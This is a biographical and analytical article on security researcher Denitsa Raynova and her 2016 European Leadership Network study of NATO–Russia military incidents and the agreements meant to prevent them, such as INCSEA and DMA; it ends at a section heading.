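# Denitsa Raynova: career and writing on NATO–Russia military risk and European security

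## Raynova's career and her work at the European Leadership Network

Denitsa Raynova is a security researcher who worked as a policy fellow and project manager at the European Leadership Network (ELN), a London security think tank that brings together former and serving European political, military and diplomatic figures. Her main publication, written with ELN colleagues Łukasz Kulesa and Thomas Frear, is a 2016 study of the rules meant to keep close encounters between Russian and Western forces from escalating. Between February 2015 and July 2018 she also wrote, alone or with others, on NATO defence budgets, the war in eastern Ukraine, relations between the EU and NATO, and nuclear disarmament.

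Nearly all the public information about Raynova's career comes from ELN, her employer at the time, and it includes her posts and her degree but very few dates.

### Education and early posts

Raynova took a postgraduate degree in Conflict, Security and Development at King's College London. She developed her interest in foreign policy and international development there, mainly in conflict and security, according to *Denitsa Raynova*, her undated staff profile at the European Leadership Network (ELN). Before joining ELN, she researched countries on Europe's edges, in Eastern Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. She speaks fluent English and Bulgarian and has a working knowledge of Arabic, Turkish and German.

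Raynova interned at Bulgaria's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and at NATO's command in Izmir, Turkey. She was in Izmir during Operation Unified Protector, the alliance's 2011 campaign in Libya, in which NATO enforced an arms embargo and a no-fly zone and bombed forces that threatened civilians. Her duties in the two internships are not on record. She then worked as a research assistant for Security Watch UK, where she helped prepare the Securing Asia 2012 summit.

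ELN does not say when she joined. Her first publication there appeared in February 2015, so she probably joined in the three years before that.

### The European Leadership Network

The European Leadership Network (ELN) began in 2011 with a focus on nuclear disarmament. Its starting point was US President Barack Obama's April 2009 speech in Prague, which called for progress towards a world without nuclear weapons. On its *About* page, ELN says its scope "quickly widened" to other dangers, including unintended war, new military technologies and the absence of dialogue and arms control. This change came at the end of 2013, a few months before the crisis over Crimea, and gave ELN's researchers more reason to write about subjects such as military budgets and Ukrainian elections.

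The organisation is a registered charity in England and Wales, with staff in London and Berlin and a network of more than 450 "past, present and future European leaders". Staff do research and organise meetings, and the members, many of them former ministers, diplomats or generals, lend their names and contacts to the results. The founders believed that such a network could make as much of a difference as national governments. This large claim is hard to test because private conversations between former and current ministers rarely leave a record. The network does explain why a small think tank could get officials from several governments to talk to its researchers.

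ELN's members have included Russians, notably the former foreign minister Igor Ivanov. This mattered because work on NATO and Russia would have carried less weight in Moscow if it had come only from Western experts. For the 2016 study, ELN consulted experts and officials from Russia, NATO countries, Finland and Sweden.

Russia has since banned ELN. In a notice headed *NATO-funded European Leadership Network has been declared undesirable* (2025), the Prosecutor General's Office of the Russian Federation accused ELN of promoting NATO expansion and an "anti-Russian agenda". It also named NATO and the British and Finnish foreign ministries among ELN's funders, and objected that ELN's publications describe the aims of Russia's war in Ukraine as invasive. A 2015 law lets prosecutors ban foreign organisations they judge a threat to Russia's constitutional order, defence or security. By October 2025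 the register of banned organisations held 269 entities, according to the EU asylum agency's *Legislation on undesirable organisations and foreign agents*. The notice does not mention Raynova or the 2016 study, and it came almost seven years after her last dated publication.

### Her two roles

The European Leadership Network's web page for the 2016 study lists Raynova as project manager, Kulesa as research director and Frear as research fellow. Her staff profile lists her as policy fellow and project manager. The profile is probably later, because it gives collaboration between NATO and the EU as her current research, and her report on that subject dates from May 2017. The added title suggests a move towards research, but she had already published two articles under her name alone in 2016, when she was a project manager.

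Her research covered European defence, nuclear security, contacts between the NATO and Russian militaries, and confidence- and security-building measures. Under these measures, states tell each other about their forces and exercises and let each other verify the information, so that nobody mistakes an exercise for the start of an attack.

Raynova also had organisational duties. She liaised with the members of ELN's network and supported a cross-party group in the British parliament, the Top Level Group of UK Parliamentarians for Multilateral Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The group dates from October 2009, before ELN was founded. ELN's *History and mission statement* for the group traces its origin to the Prague speech and to a January 2007 article in the *Wall Street Journal*, in which four senior American statesmen, Henry Kissinger, George Shultz, William Perry and Sam Nunn,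 argued for nuclear disarmament.

Its 16 members at the launch included three former defence chiefs and almost all the foreign and defence ministers of the previous two decades, the British American Security Information Council reported in *Top UK group backs nuclear disarmament*. Des Browne, a former defence secretary who later chaired ELN, wanted politicians to bring the nuclear debate into the open.

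The word "multilateral" in the group's name places it on one side of a long British argument. Unilateralists want Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other states do. The Top Level Group holds that disarmament can come only in steps that several states take together, and only if each step leaves them secure. Its stated aims were to keep the British government committed to a leading role, to help persuade the United States to ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear test explosions, and to promote a further treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons. In the European Leadership Network's *Open Letter from Members of the TLG to President Trump*, members also urged Donald Trump to keep the United States in the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme.

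ELN describes Raynova's role as facilitating this work. She was not a member of the group, and there is no record of her drafting any of its statements, so its positions are those of its members. The post put her in regular contact with people who had run British defence policy, and her later writing on disarmament deals with the same subjects.

### The break of 2014

Raynova's first ELN publication came out eleven months after Russia annexed Crimea, and everything she published up to the end of 2016 deals with a consequence of the annexation. Russian troops seized the Ukrainian peninsula in late February 2014, and Moscow declared it part of Russia on 18 March. On 1 April NATO's foreign ministers suspended all practical civilian and military cooperation with Russia. Later that month armed, Russian-backed separatists began taking over towns in the Donbas, Ukraine's industrial east, and war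 followed.

"Practical cooperation" meant joint projects, not political talks. NATO and Russia had run these projects through the NATO–Russia Council, a forum they set up in 2002. One of them, the Cooperative Airspace Initiative (CAI), a system the two sides had used to share air traffic data since 2011, stopped with the rest. The ministers left the Council open for meetings of ambassadors, but it did not meet between June 2014 and April 2016.

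The two sides therefore had fewer ways to talk just as their aircraft and ships were meeting more often. In November 2014 ELN published a report on a series of close calls, and newspapers in several countries covered the report. Such an encounter is a hazardous incident if it risks loss of life or escalation, whether it involves only armed forces or also civilians, such as passengers on an airliner that crosses a military jet's path.

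Governments had two broad kinds of response to the new situation. One was deterrence, which means persuading an opponent not to attack by convincing it that it would lose more than it gained. A state can threaten to retaliate, or it can deploy enough forces that the attack would probably fail. Both methods depend on the opponent's leaders weighing what they might gain and lose, and believing that the threat is serious.

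Deterrence does much less to prevent events that nobody intended. A threat of retaliation may make commanders more careful, but it cannot rule out a fighter pilot misjudging a close pass and hitting a patrol plane. The two governments would then have to work out, quickly and on poor information, whether the collision was an attack. Risk reduction consists of rules, contacts and information exchange meant to keep such accidents and misunderstandings from leading to conflict. The United States and Russia made one such arrangement in October 2015, when both were flying combat missions over Syria. They did not publish the text, but the European Leadership Network understood it to require a safe distance between aircraft and to specify radio frequencies, with a communication line on the ground in case those failed.

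The two policies can conflict. Forces sent to deter have to be visible and close to the opponent, which leads to more encounters. A government that hopes to worry its opponent by being unpredictable also loses some of that effect when it agrees to predictable conduct. Still, states have often pursued both policies at once. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for their navies in 1972, while each had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other. Raynova and her co-authors wrote in that tradition. They took the military confrontation as given and examined how to make it less prone to accidents.

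### Publications

Eight publications from her ELN years carry Raynova's name.

| Date | Subject | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2015 | Defence budgets of NATO members | Ian Kearns |
| 15 January 2016 | Local elections in the Donbas | None |
| 5 May 2016 | The Minsk II peace process in Ukraine | None |
| 2016 | Hazardous incidents between Russia and the West | Łukasz Kulesa, Thomas Frear |
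| 15 May 2017 | Relations between the EU and NATO | Julia Himmrich |
| December 2017 | The treaty banning nuclear weapons | Shatabhisha Shetty |
| 4 May 2018 | The future of non-proliferation and disarmament | Shatabhisha Shetty |
| 13 July 2018 | Security in the Western Balkans | None |

Six of the eight publications appear in *Raynova, Denitsa*, an author listing in European Sources Online, a database run from Cardiff. The listing omits the 2016 study and the July 2018 note, and there may also be short commentaries that neither the database nor ELN now lists under her name.

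Her co-authors were all ELN colleagues. Kearns, a co-founder, was the network's director until July 2016. Shetty, another co-founder, was deputy director for more than ten years and, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Shatabhisha Shetty*, had helped set up the Top Level Group in 2009. The European Leadership Network's staff profiles *Łukasz Kulesa*, *Thomas Frear* and *Julia Himmrich* cover the other three. Kulesa, a Polish specialist in deterrence and arms control, was research director from 2014 to 2019. Frear was a research fellow who worked on confidence-building measures and Russian security, and Himmrich was a research fellow on European defence.

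Four of the five joint works thus had a co-author who held a more senior post than Raynova. No public source shows how the co-authors divided the work, and the Cardiff database lists names alphabetically, so their order there does not indicate who contributed more. It is safest to treat each joint text as the shared view of everyone who signed it.

The three pieces published under Raynova's name alone are short. The last, unlike the other two, summarises a meeting that ELN held in the House of Lords on 27 and 28 June 2018 on political, security and economic conditions in the Western Balkans and how to promote stability and democratic reform there. Browne co-chaired the meeting with Fatmir Mediu, a former Albanian defence minister. Such a summary reports what the participants discussed, so it is more evidence of Raynova's work as an organiser than of her own opinions.

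It is also the last dated item found in her public record, which ends in 2018. ELN now heads her profile "Former Policy Fellow and Project Manager", but the profile still describes her work in the present tense and does not say when she left. No later post was found on the page of any employer or institution.

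## The 2016 study of dangerous encounters and the rules that govern them

In *Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (2016), Kulesa, Frear and Raynova asked whether the agreements then in force between Russia and Western states could keep a close encounter between their forces from turning into a crisis. They concluded that the agreements worked fairly well within their narrow scope, but that too few states had them and that they gave civilian ships and aircraft little protection.

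The Carnegie Corporation of New York, an American foundation, supported the study, and the British and Swiss foreign ministries helped pay for the fieldwork. Britain, a NATO member, had its own stake in the subject, though the authors state that the views are theirs alone.

The authors compared the agreements, sorting their provisions by purpose, such as restraint, communication and response to an incident. They also interviewed academics, think-tank researchers and officials from foreign and defence ministries about how the agreements worked in seven countries. They gathered Russian experts' views on a trip to Moscow in July 2016 and checked some points at a workshop in Brussels that September. Readers can check the comparison against the agreements but cannot easily verify the interviews, because the authors mostly cite their interviewees as unnamed officials or experts.

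The note on authors describes Raynova as "Project Manager and Research Associate", so she already had a research title in 2016.

### How dangerous were the encounters?

The study builds on *Dangerous Brinkmanship* (Frear, Kulesa and Kearns, 2014), a report that ELN published in November 2014 and that Raynova did not write. *Dangerous Brinkmanship* used open sources to list almost 40 incidents in the eight months after Russia took Crimea, and sorted them by risk. Three were "high risk", meaning they could easily have caused deaths or a direct military confrontation. In the first, on 3 March 2014, an airliner flying from Copenhagen to Rome with 132 passengers narrowly missed a Russian reconnaissance plane that was not transmitting its position. The other two were the abduction of an Estonian security officer by Russian agents and a Swedish hunt for a suspected submarine near Stockholm. Eleven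 more were "serious", including mock attacks and close passes over warships. The remaining 25 or so were near routine.

By March 2015 ELN's list had grown to more than 60 incidents in a year. Kulesa and colleagues also report that NATO aircraft intercepted Russian aircraft over 400 times around Europe in 2015. Baltic Air Policing, the mission in which allies take turns guarding the airspace of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, made 160 of those intercepts. They also cite 16 incidents over the Baltic Sea in 2014 between civil aircraft and "non-cooperative" military ones. In two of these, pilots and air traffic controllers reported that a collision would have been very likely without avoiding action.

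The last figure comes from the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's regulator. EASA calls a military flight non-cooperative if it has no flight plan, no contact with civil air traffic control and no active transponder (a device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity and altitude), or if nobody has coordinated it with civil controllers. The study reports a threefold rise in incidents since 2012, but Algar Ruiz (2015), in the EASA presentation *Results of EASA's analysis*, lists four in 2012, six in 2013 and 16 in 2014, a fourfold rise. The number of non-cooperative flights did triple. Six countries, not including Russia, supplied the data. EASA rated the risk as acceptable only for a short period.

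These numbers measure different things, so adding them up would be a mistake. An intercept is usually routine. Fighters take off, identify an aircraft and follow it for a while. The number of intercepts depends on how often Russian aircraft fly and how many fighters NATO has ready to meet them. In 2014, NATO raised its Baltic force from four fighters to 16.

ELN's list includes only encounters that a government or a journalist has revealed. Frear and colleagues noted that NATO states had begun to release more information, partly to signal that they were ready to respond, so some of the apparent increase in encounters may be due to greater disclosure. Estonia's record is harder to explain this way because it includes earlier years for comparison. Its airspace was violated six times in roughly the first nine months of 2014, compared with seven times in the whole period from 2006 to 2013. Some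 of these violations may still have been innocent, since many of the flights crossed a small island where controllers in St Petersburg, not Tallinn, manage the air traffic, and most of the aircraft were transports.

Counts of incidents can also be too low. In a March 2022 order, *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), a U.S. Navy admiral told American commanders that they were underreporting incidents with Russia. The admiral explained that an encounter a crew judged "safe and professional" could still break the rules, and that a simulated attack from beyond visual range might go unreported.

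The figures are good evidence that encounters between the two sides were becoming more frequent and that some were reckless, but they do not measure the probability that an encounter would end in deaths, let alone war.

In one encounter, on 24 November 2015, Turkish F-16s shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber near the Syrian border, and the pilot died. Turkish officials said he had ignored repeated warnings to change course. Kulesa and colleagues describe it as the first incident between Russia and a NATO member since the Cold War to kill military personnel, and say it was foreseeable. Russian jets had repeatedly entered Turkish airspace over the same province on 3 and 4 October, and Turkey had shot down a Russian-made drone on 16 October.

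Russia responded by halting Turkish imports and sharply cutting tourism to Turkey, and work on a planned gas pipeline stopped. Relations began to recover only in June 2016, when the Turkish president offered condolences to the pilot's family. The case supports the authors' concern about the damage an incident can do. But it also counts against the idea that one death would lead quickly to war, because both governments had strong reasons to stop escalating and did so.

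Russian officials instead blamed NATO for the danger, saying that it had increased its surveillance flights and deployments near Russia's borders since 2014 and that Russia had to react. They said their own crews flew professionally and within international rules, while some NATO aircraft near Russia flew with their transponders off. Russian experts told the authors that their country was "simply returning" to a level of military activity that suited its status, after a long period of weakness. This is partly true. Russia had cut its exercises and long-range flights in the 1990s and resumed regular bomber patrols in 2007, so part of the increase predates the crisis over Ukraine.

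The authors accepted that NATO was more active, but found no official information or other sign that its forces had behaved as dangerously as Russia's. Most of their evidence came from Western governments and media, which would be slower to report Western misconduct. ELN's 2014 list includes British fighters making several passes of a Russian warship in the Baltic. But it lists nothing by Western forces comparable to the twelve passes that a Russian jet made of the American destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Black Sea in April 2014, or to an armed Russian fighter's flight within 10 metres of a Swedish plane that July.

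### Incidents at Sea Agreements

An Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) sets rules for how two countries' warships and naval aircraft behave near each other on and over the high seas. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first on 25 May 1972, after their ships and aircraft had harassed each other for several years. In May 1967 an American destroyer, USS Walker, collided with Soviet destroyers twice in two days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed while flying low near an American aircraft carrier. Naval officers took part in drafting the rules, which partly explains why they are so practical.

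The agreement covers an encounter from beginning to end:

1. A navy that plans something dangerous to shipping or aircraft, such as a missile test, broadcasts a warning to mariners, as a rule three to five days ahead.
2. When ships meet, they follow the international collision regulations and keep well clear of each other. A ship that is watching another keeps far enough away not to "embarrass or endanger" it. Ships also stay out of the other side's formations and do not hinder a vessel that is launching aircraft or taking on supplies.
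3. Crews do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side. They do not launch objects towards its ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots do not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.
4. Ships signal what they are about to do. They use the International Code of Signals, a standard set of flags, lights and radio messages, and an agreed table of special signals for military manoeuvres.
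5. If something goes wrong, the two navies exchange information through their naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals.
6. Once a year, delegations from both navies meet to go through the incidents and see whether the rules need to change.

The rules on distance give no figure in metres, so captains can judge the conditions for themselves, but the two sides can also disagree about whether a ship came too close. In June 2016 an American destroyer, USS Gravely, and a Russian frigate sailed close to each other in the Mediterranean, and Russia accused the American ship of breaking the agreement. A few days later the same frigate came within 150 yards of an American carrier that was operating aircraft.

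The annual meeting makes up for some of this vagueness, because each side can bring complaints to officers with the authority to change what their fleet does. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how it worked when relations were strained. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States complained of Soviet violations against USS Harlan County, a landing ship observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. American officials considered postponing the meeting due in Moscow that May. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might then accuse the United States of breaching the accord, and that the meeting was the proper place to seek redress. The delegation went, but declined the usual lavish entertainment. In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, told reporters that when Americans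 raised a pattern of harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". The Americans had in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

The number of incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began With a Lie* (2016). Lehman also said in 1985 that it was "way down", according to the Federation of American Scientists. Better relations in the 1970s may explain part of the decline. The best evidence that the agreement itself helped is that the meetings continued, and changed behaviour, after relations had soured. The two navies were still holding the meetings in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

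An INCSEA does not apply over land or in territorial waters, and it covers submarines only when they are on the surface.

### Dangerous Military Activities agreements

In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union made a second agreement, on Dangerous Military Activities (DMA), to deal with some of these omissions. It extends the rules to all armed forces, including armies, and to activity near or inside the other side's territory, but it applies only in peacetime. The text, in the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), names four kinds of activity that the parties must try to prevent.

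A crew that enters the other side's territory by accident or because of an emergency must keep trying to make radio contact. The other side gives it instructions, and the crew either leaves or goes to a place that the other side chooses. There, the other side must look after the crew, protect its equipment, help with repairs and let it contact its own defence attaché or consulate.

Lasers, which can blind a pilot or damage sensors, have their own procedure. Troops who intend to use one in a way that could cause harm try to warn the other side first. Anyone who believes a laser is endangering them calls the other side, which must investigate and switch the laser off if the danger is real. A similar rule covers interference with command and control networks, which commanders use to direct their forces. Jamming that cuts a unit off from its headquarters may look like the start of an attack,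 so a unit that detects it can inform the other side, which must stop if it finds it is responsible.

The fourth activity is obstructing the other side's forces in a Special Caution Area, a region where both sides have forces and agree to take extra care, with their commanders in constant contact. Either government can propose such an area, but the other can refuse, and either can end the arrangement later. As of 2016, the United States and Russia had never set one up.

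The DMA is also much more specific about communication than the original INCSEA, which had only a single radio channel as a fallback for flags and lights. Under the DMA, aircraft call each other on 121.5 or 243.0 MHz and then move to another agreed frequency, ships use 156.8 MHz, and ground units use 44.0 MHz. If the crews have no common language, they use a list of set phrases. If the radio fails, they use visual signals.

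Turkey and Russia had an INCSEA in 2015 but no DMA, and the Su-24 was flying near a land border. A DMA would have given both sides fixed frequencies and a procedure for a plane that had strayed, which might have helped if the Russian crew had made a mistake or had not heard the warnings. It would have done little if they were ignoring the warnings. The procedure is for unintended entry, and Turkey was complaining of repeated violations over several weeks. A DMA also leaves each party's right of self-defence intact.

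### The Vienna Document, shared radar and civil aviation rules

The Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures, has far more members than any of these agreements. It covers the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia, all the NATO countries, Finland and Sweden. A government worried about another's unusual military activity can ask for an explanation. The other has up to 48 hours to reply, and the first can then ask for a meeting within another 48 hours. The document also provides for cooperation after a hazardous incident. These measures can help calm a dispute that builds over days, but the document contains no rules for pilots in a near miss, who have only seconds to react.

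The Cooperative Airspace Initiative (CAI), the air traffic system that NATO and Russia shared until 2014, worked in real time. NATO had control centres in Norway, Poland and Turkey, and Russia had them in Murmansk, Kaliningrad and Rostov-on-Don. These centres passed radar tracks through coordination centres in Warsaw and Moscow, which also had a direct telephone link. The two sides conceived the system after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to deal with terrorists, and they tested it in 2011 with an exercise in which both sent up fighters in response to a simulated airliner hijacking.

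This purpose limited the CAI's value for encounters between the two militaries. The full air picture, including military data, never came into use because the Baltic states had concerns. Reviving the CAI as it stood in 2014 would therefore have restored a useful telephone line and a shared view of civil traffic, but would not have shown each side where the other's fighters were.

Civil aviation rules leave a similar gap. The 1944 Chicago Convention, which governs international civil flight, does not bind military aircraft. It requires only that states ensure their military pilots show "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft, a phrase it does not define. A military pilot who crosses a busy airline route over the high seas with the transponder off may therefore be acting dangerously but legally. NATO's policy, adopted in 2015, was to follow civil rules except in cases of "imperative operational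 necessities". This exception allows NATO crews to switch off transponders too, but the policy requires such aircraft to have radar good enough to keep them apart from others.

In 2011 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil flight, offered to host regular talks between civil and military authorities. Kulesa and colleagues called the failure to accept this offer a "direct precursor" to the near collisions over the Baltic. Their evidence does not support so strong a claim, since nobody can know whether talks would have changed what the pilots did. Experts from the Baltic region, including Russians, began meeting under ICAO in 2015 and agreed on technical recommendations.

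### The states without an agreement

In 2016, 12 of NATO's 28 members had an INCSEA with Russia and four had a DMA. Three had both, so 15 members had neither.

| States | INCSEA | DMA |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada, Greece | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Norway, Spain, Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey | Yes | No |
| Czech Republic | No | Yes |
| Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and nine other NATO members | No | No |
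| Finland, Sweden (not then in NATO) | No | No |

Which NATO states had agreements with Russia has more to do with history than with need. Most of the agreements in the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* date from 1972 to 1991. Poland, Romania and Bulgaria were Soviet allies for nearly all of that period, and the Baltic states were part of the Soviet Union. As a result, Portugal had an agreement with Russia on naval encounters and Estonia did not. The Czech Republic, which has no coast and no border with Russia, had the more extensive kind of agreement, while Norway, which borders Russia, had only an INCSEA. Turkey and Russia signed their agreement later, in 2004, and it took effect in 2008.

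Some of these gaps remain. Denmark, which also had no agreement in 2016, refused in October 2026 to discuss one, according to a Russian embassy statement reported by Карташов (2026) in *Дания отказалась от предложения РФ по предотвращению инцидентов на море*. The embassy complained of three dangerous approaches by Danish forces to Russian warships since August 2025, including one in which a helicopter came within 10 metres. In September 2026 a Russian corvette fired two red signal flares towards a Danish helicopter. This is Russia's version of events, but an INCSEA covers encounters of this kind.

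### The case of the Aranda

The authors used the case of the Aranda, a Finnish Environment Institute research vessel that monitors the Baltic Sea, to illustrate what the missing agreements could mean. On 2 August 2014 the ship was in international waters east of the Swedish island of Gotland, with Swedish scientists on board, when a Russian warship radioed it to change course. A submarine was nearby. A month later a Russian helicopter approached the Aranda several times, and a warship then passed close to it.

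Reports differ on how the ship responded. In the Reuters report *Russian Navy Interfered With Baltic Sea Research Vessel, Finland Says*, Rosendahl (2014) writes that the Aranda received two radio requests in August, obeying the first and ignoring the second. According to the Associated Press' *Finland* (2014), the institute said that the ship had not changed course or speed in either month.

People also disagreed about how serious the encounters were. Some of those on board felt threatened. But the captain had not thought the situation dangerous enough to report, and Finland's transport safety agency found no risk of an accident, according to Radio Canada International's *Finland* (2014). The foreign ministry saw no legal question to raise and took no diplomatic action. ELN had classed the case as near routine in 2014. Two years later Kulesa, Frear and Raynova called it "harassment", which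 fairly describes how it felt to some on board but goes further than the Finnish authorities did.

Finland had no INCSEA with Russia, but other rules were in force. The collision regulations set out how both ships should keep clear of each other, and the International Code of Signals gave them a way to communicate. Neither gave the Russian navy a right to order a civilian vessel off its course on the high seas.

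Kulesa and colleagues argued that the encounter "would clearly have benefited" from the INCSEA provision under which ships make more use of the code to show their intentions. This is doubtful, because the provision concerns the two navies' own ships and the Aranda was a civilian one. The United States and the Soviet Union added a protocol on non-military ships in 1973, but it only bans simulated attacks on them, and no one accused the Russians of simulating one on the Aranda. Any ship can use the code without a treaty, and in August the Russians had made their wishes known by radio. Even the duty to warn mariners of dangerous exercises would have added little, since Russia already had that duty under its other agreements and, by Kulesa and colleagues' own account, had repeatedly ignored it.

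An INCSEA would have been more useful after the incident than during it. Finland's navy could have raised the matter through its attaché in Moscow and again at a yearly meeting, without the foreign ministry having to decide whether the case deserved a formal protest. To protect the Aranda during the incident, Finland would have needed an agreement with wider rules on civilian ships than those in the American model.

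The Aranda met the Russian navy again on 21 April 2015, also east of Gotland. A warship asked it to move away from a submarine, and it did. An hour later the Russians asked again, but the crew refused because they were taking samples. The Russian captain advised them not to head east, where two warships and the submarine were operating. The warship later passed about 600 metres away. The Finnish Environment Institute (2015) reported that nobody on board felt threatened and that the two sides had settled the matter "in mutual agreement". Finland still had no INCSEA, but after the 2014 encounters the institute and the shipping company had clarified their instructions to the crew for such situations.

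## How the rules worked in practice, and what the authors proposed

Kulesa, Frear and Raynova studied four NATO countries that each had an INCSEA agreement with Russia. Officials in all four valued these agreements but disagreed about what else they needed. The Americans and British saw little reason for new rules, the Norwegians wanted to update theirs, and the Germans preferred measures that would cover all of Europe.

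### Four NATO countries

The United States had more ways of managing encounters with Russia than any other ally, but in practice it relied on the INCSEA. American officials used it to request information and lodge complaints, often through the military attaché in Moscow. The two navies held their yearly meeting in 2015 and 2016, but not in 2014.

American forces also teach the procedures to allies on joint exercises, and NATO uses the INCSEA signals wherever its forces might meet Russian ones. A Polish ship on a NATO mission can therefore follow the same rules as an American one. But Russia has not promised Poland that it will follow them too, and the two countries have no yearly meeting where Poland could raise complaints.

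The DMA, which extends to all armed forces, had nearly fallen out of use. Kulesa and colleagues report that its joint commission had met only twice since 1989. ELN and the Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank, held a private workshop in Brussels on 21 and 22 September 2016, with participants from eight countries, including Russia, and from NATO and the OSCE. Experts there thought the DMAs had useful features but said that few people knew of them. *Avoiding Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Kulesa, Raynova and Frear, 2016) records the discussion without naming the speakers.

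British officials were satisfied with their INCSEA, which dates from 1986. They also had an emergency telephone line to Russia's National Defence Control Centre, which they had used once, over an incident in the air. They said there had been no incident at sea, as the agreement defines one, since the crisis began. Kulesa and colleagues concluded that the agreement was working well. But the last yearly meeting had apparently taken place in 2014, and the Russian navy had still not responded to changes Britain proposed in a review begun that year. Regular meetings had made the American agreement effective in the 1980s.

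Norway's experience was more troubling. Its agreement was in force, and its officials had met the Russians in Moscow in September 2015. But the Russians reportedly held that a genuinely dangerous incident would mean the agreement had failed and no longer applied. The Norwegians thought the agreement existed to deal with such incidents, and they feared they might lose it if they insisted on calling a Russian action dangerous.

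A government in this position has a reason to play down incidents, so the absence of formal complaints is poor evidence that an INCSEA is working, in Norway or elsewhere. In late 2014 the media reported that a Norwegian fighter had made an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a Russian MiG. The two countries' coast guards and border guards stayed in contact with each other, but the INCSEA, unlike the American DMA, did not cover encounters between such forces.

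Germany had no serious incidents of its own to report. In late 2014 it proposed a direct crisis line between NATO and Russian commanders, which seems to have meant updating and testing an existing line. It also wanted the Vienna Document to provide for fact-finding missions that the states under scrutiny could not block.

Several experts told the authors that Russia considered itself bound by its agreements. But it judged possible partners by their military strength. It gave the most weight to its agreements with the United States and Britain, and until 2016 it showed little interest in talks with weaker neighbours.

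### Finland and Sweden

Finland had two agreements with Russia meant to build military confidence, one for an extra evaluation visit each year and the other for visits to naval bases. Neither covered encounters between their forces, for which Finland relied on its border guard. Finnish border commissioners could call a meeting with their Russian counterparts whenever they saw a need. The two services exchanged information every day, and officials met monthly to review all open incidents. The Finnish Border Guard even led the investigation when a military aircraft violated Finnish airspace.

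These contacts dealt with incidents after they happened, because no line connected the two militaries in real time. Kulesa and colleagues argued that Finland should want such a line, but the Finnish defence ministry told them it had no interest in an agreement on incidents, with Russia alone or with a group of states. The working relationship also had limits. In January and February 2016, Russia helped thousands of refugees cross the border in the far north, and the Finns feared it would use such pressure again.

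Sweden had far less contact with Russia. On government instructions, Swedish officials did not invite Russian military attachés to their meetings, and talks on a submarine rescue agreement ended because of Russia's actions in Ukraine. Meanwhile, the Russian navy repeatedly interfered with ships laying an electricity cable between Sweden and Lithuania, and once forced a vessel away from the site for ten hours. Russia did not reply to diplomatic protests.

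An INCSEA depends on attachés to pass on complaints, so Sweden could not easily have operated one. In May 1989 Sweden had proposed a single incidents agreement among all the Baltic coastal states. The proposal found little support at the time, but the authors suggested reviving it.

### Drones, submarines and transponders

Kulesa and colleagues called the existing arrangements "partly outdated and inadequate to deal with new advances in military technology". They gave aerial and naval drones as examples, along with submerged submarines, which are not a new technology.

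The Norwegians wanted their agreement to cover drones, as the American one already seemed to. The British had not discussed the matter with Russia, and any change was likely to be slow. Since the British and Norwegian texts closely follow the American one, the difference may come more from how officials read the agreements than from their content. The authors were inconsistent here too, listing drones among the things the agreements leave out after reporting that the American one seemed to include them.

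New wording would not solve every problem with drones. The INCSEA rules assume a crew that can see signals, answer the radio and judge a safe distance. A drone's operator may be hundreds of kilometres away, and the other side may not know who the operator is. The authors wanted updated agreements to account for drones but drafted no rules for them. None of Raynova's known publications is about artificial intelligence or autonomous weapons.

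Submarines are difficult for another reason, because they depend on staying hidden. Norway wanted rules for them. Kulesa and colleagues thought Britain might benefit too, because Russian submarines had reportedly become more active near the Clyde estuary, the route to sea for Britain's nuclear-armed submarines. Experts on the American agreement were doubtful. A submerged submarine cannot use the flags, lights and radio an INCSEA relies on, and announcing its position would defeat its purpose.

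One alternative is to keep submarines apart by assigning them different waters, as NATO navies do among themselves. *Reducing Military Risk in Europe* (Anthony 2019), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), likens the NATO system to air traffic control. Allies can tell one another where their submarines will be because they do not need to hide from each other, as NATO and Russia do.

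Transponders are technically simpler but were just as hard politically. On 1 July 2016 the Finnish president, Sauli Niinistö, proposed to Vladimir Putin that military aircraft use them over the Baltic Sea. Putin responded well, and Russia took the idea to the NATO–Russia Council that month. Kulesa and colleagues suspected that Russia liked the subject because some NATO aircraft also flew with transponders off, which put the two sides on a more equal footing. Workshop participants added that many Russian military aircraft were thought to have no transponders, and that Russia had not offered to use them over the Black Sea.

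In August Russia invited countries in the region to talks on preventing incidents, without success. The authors list Finland among those countries, but elsewhere they report Niinistö's surprise that Finland had not been approached.

Kulesa and colleagues also wanted all militaries to share primary radar data with civilian air traffic controllers, as many already did, so that controllers could steer airliners clear of military aircraft. Primary radar detects an aircraft by the radio waves that bounce off it, whether or not it has a transponder. This was one of their best proposals, because it did not need Russia's consent and would help even if Russian pilots changed nothing.

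### Six options for reform

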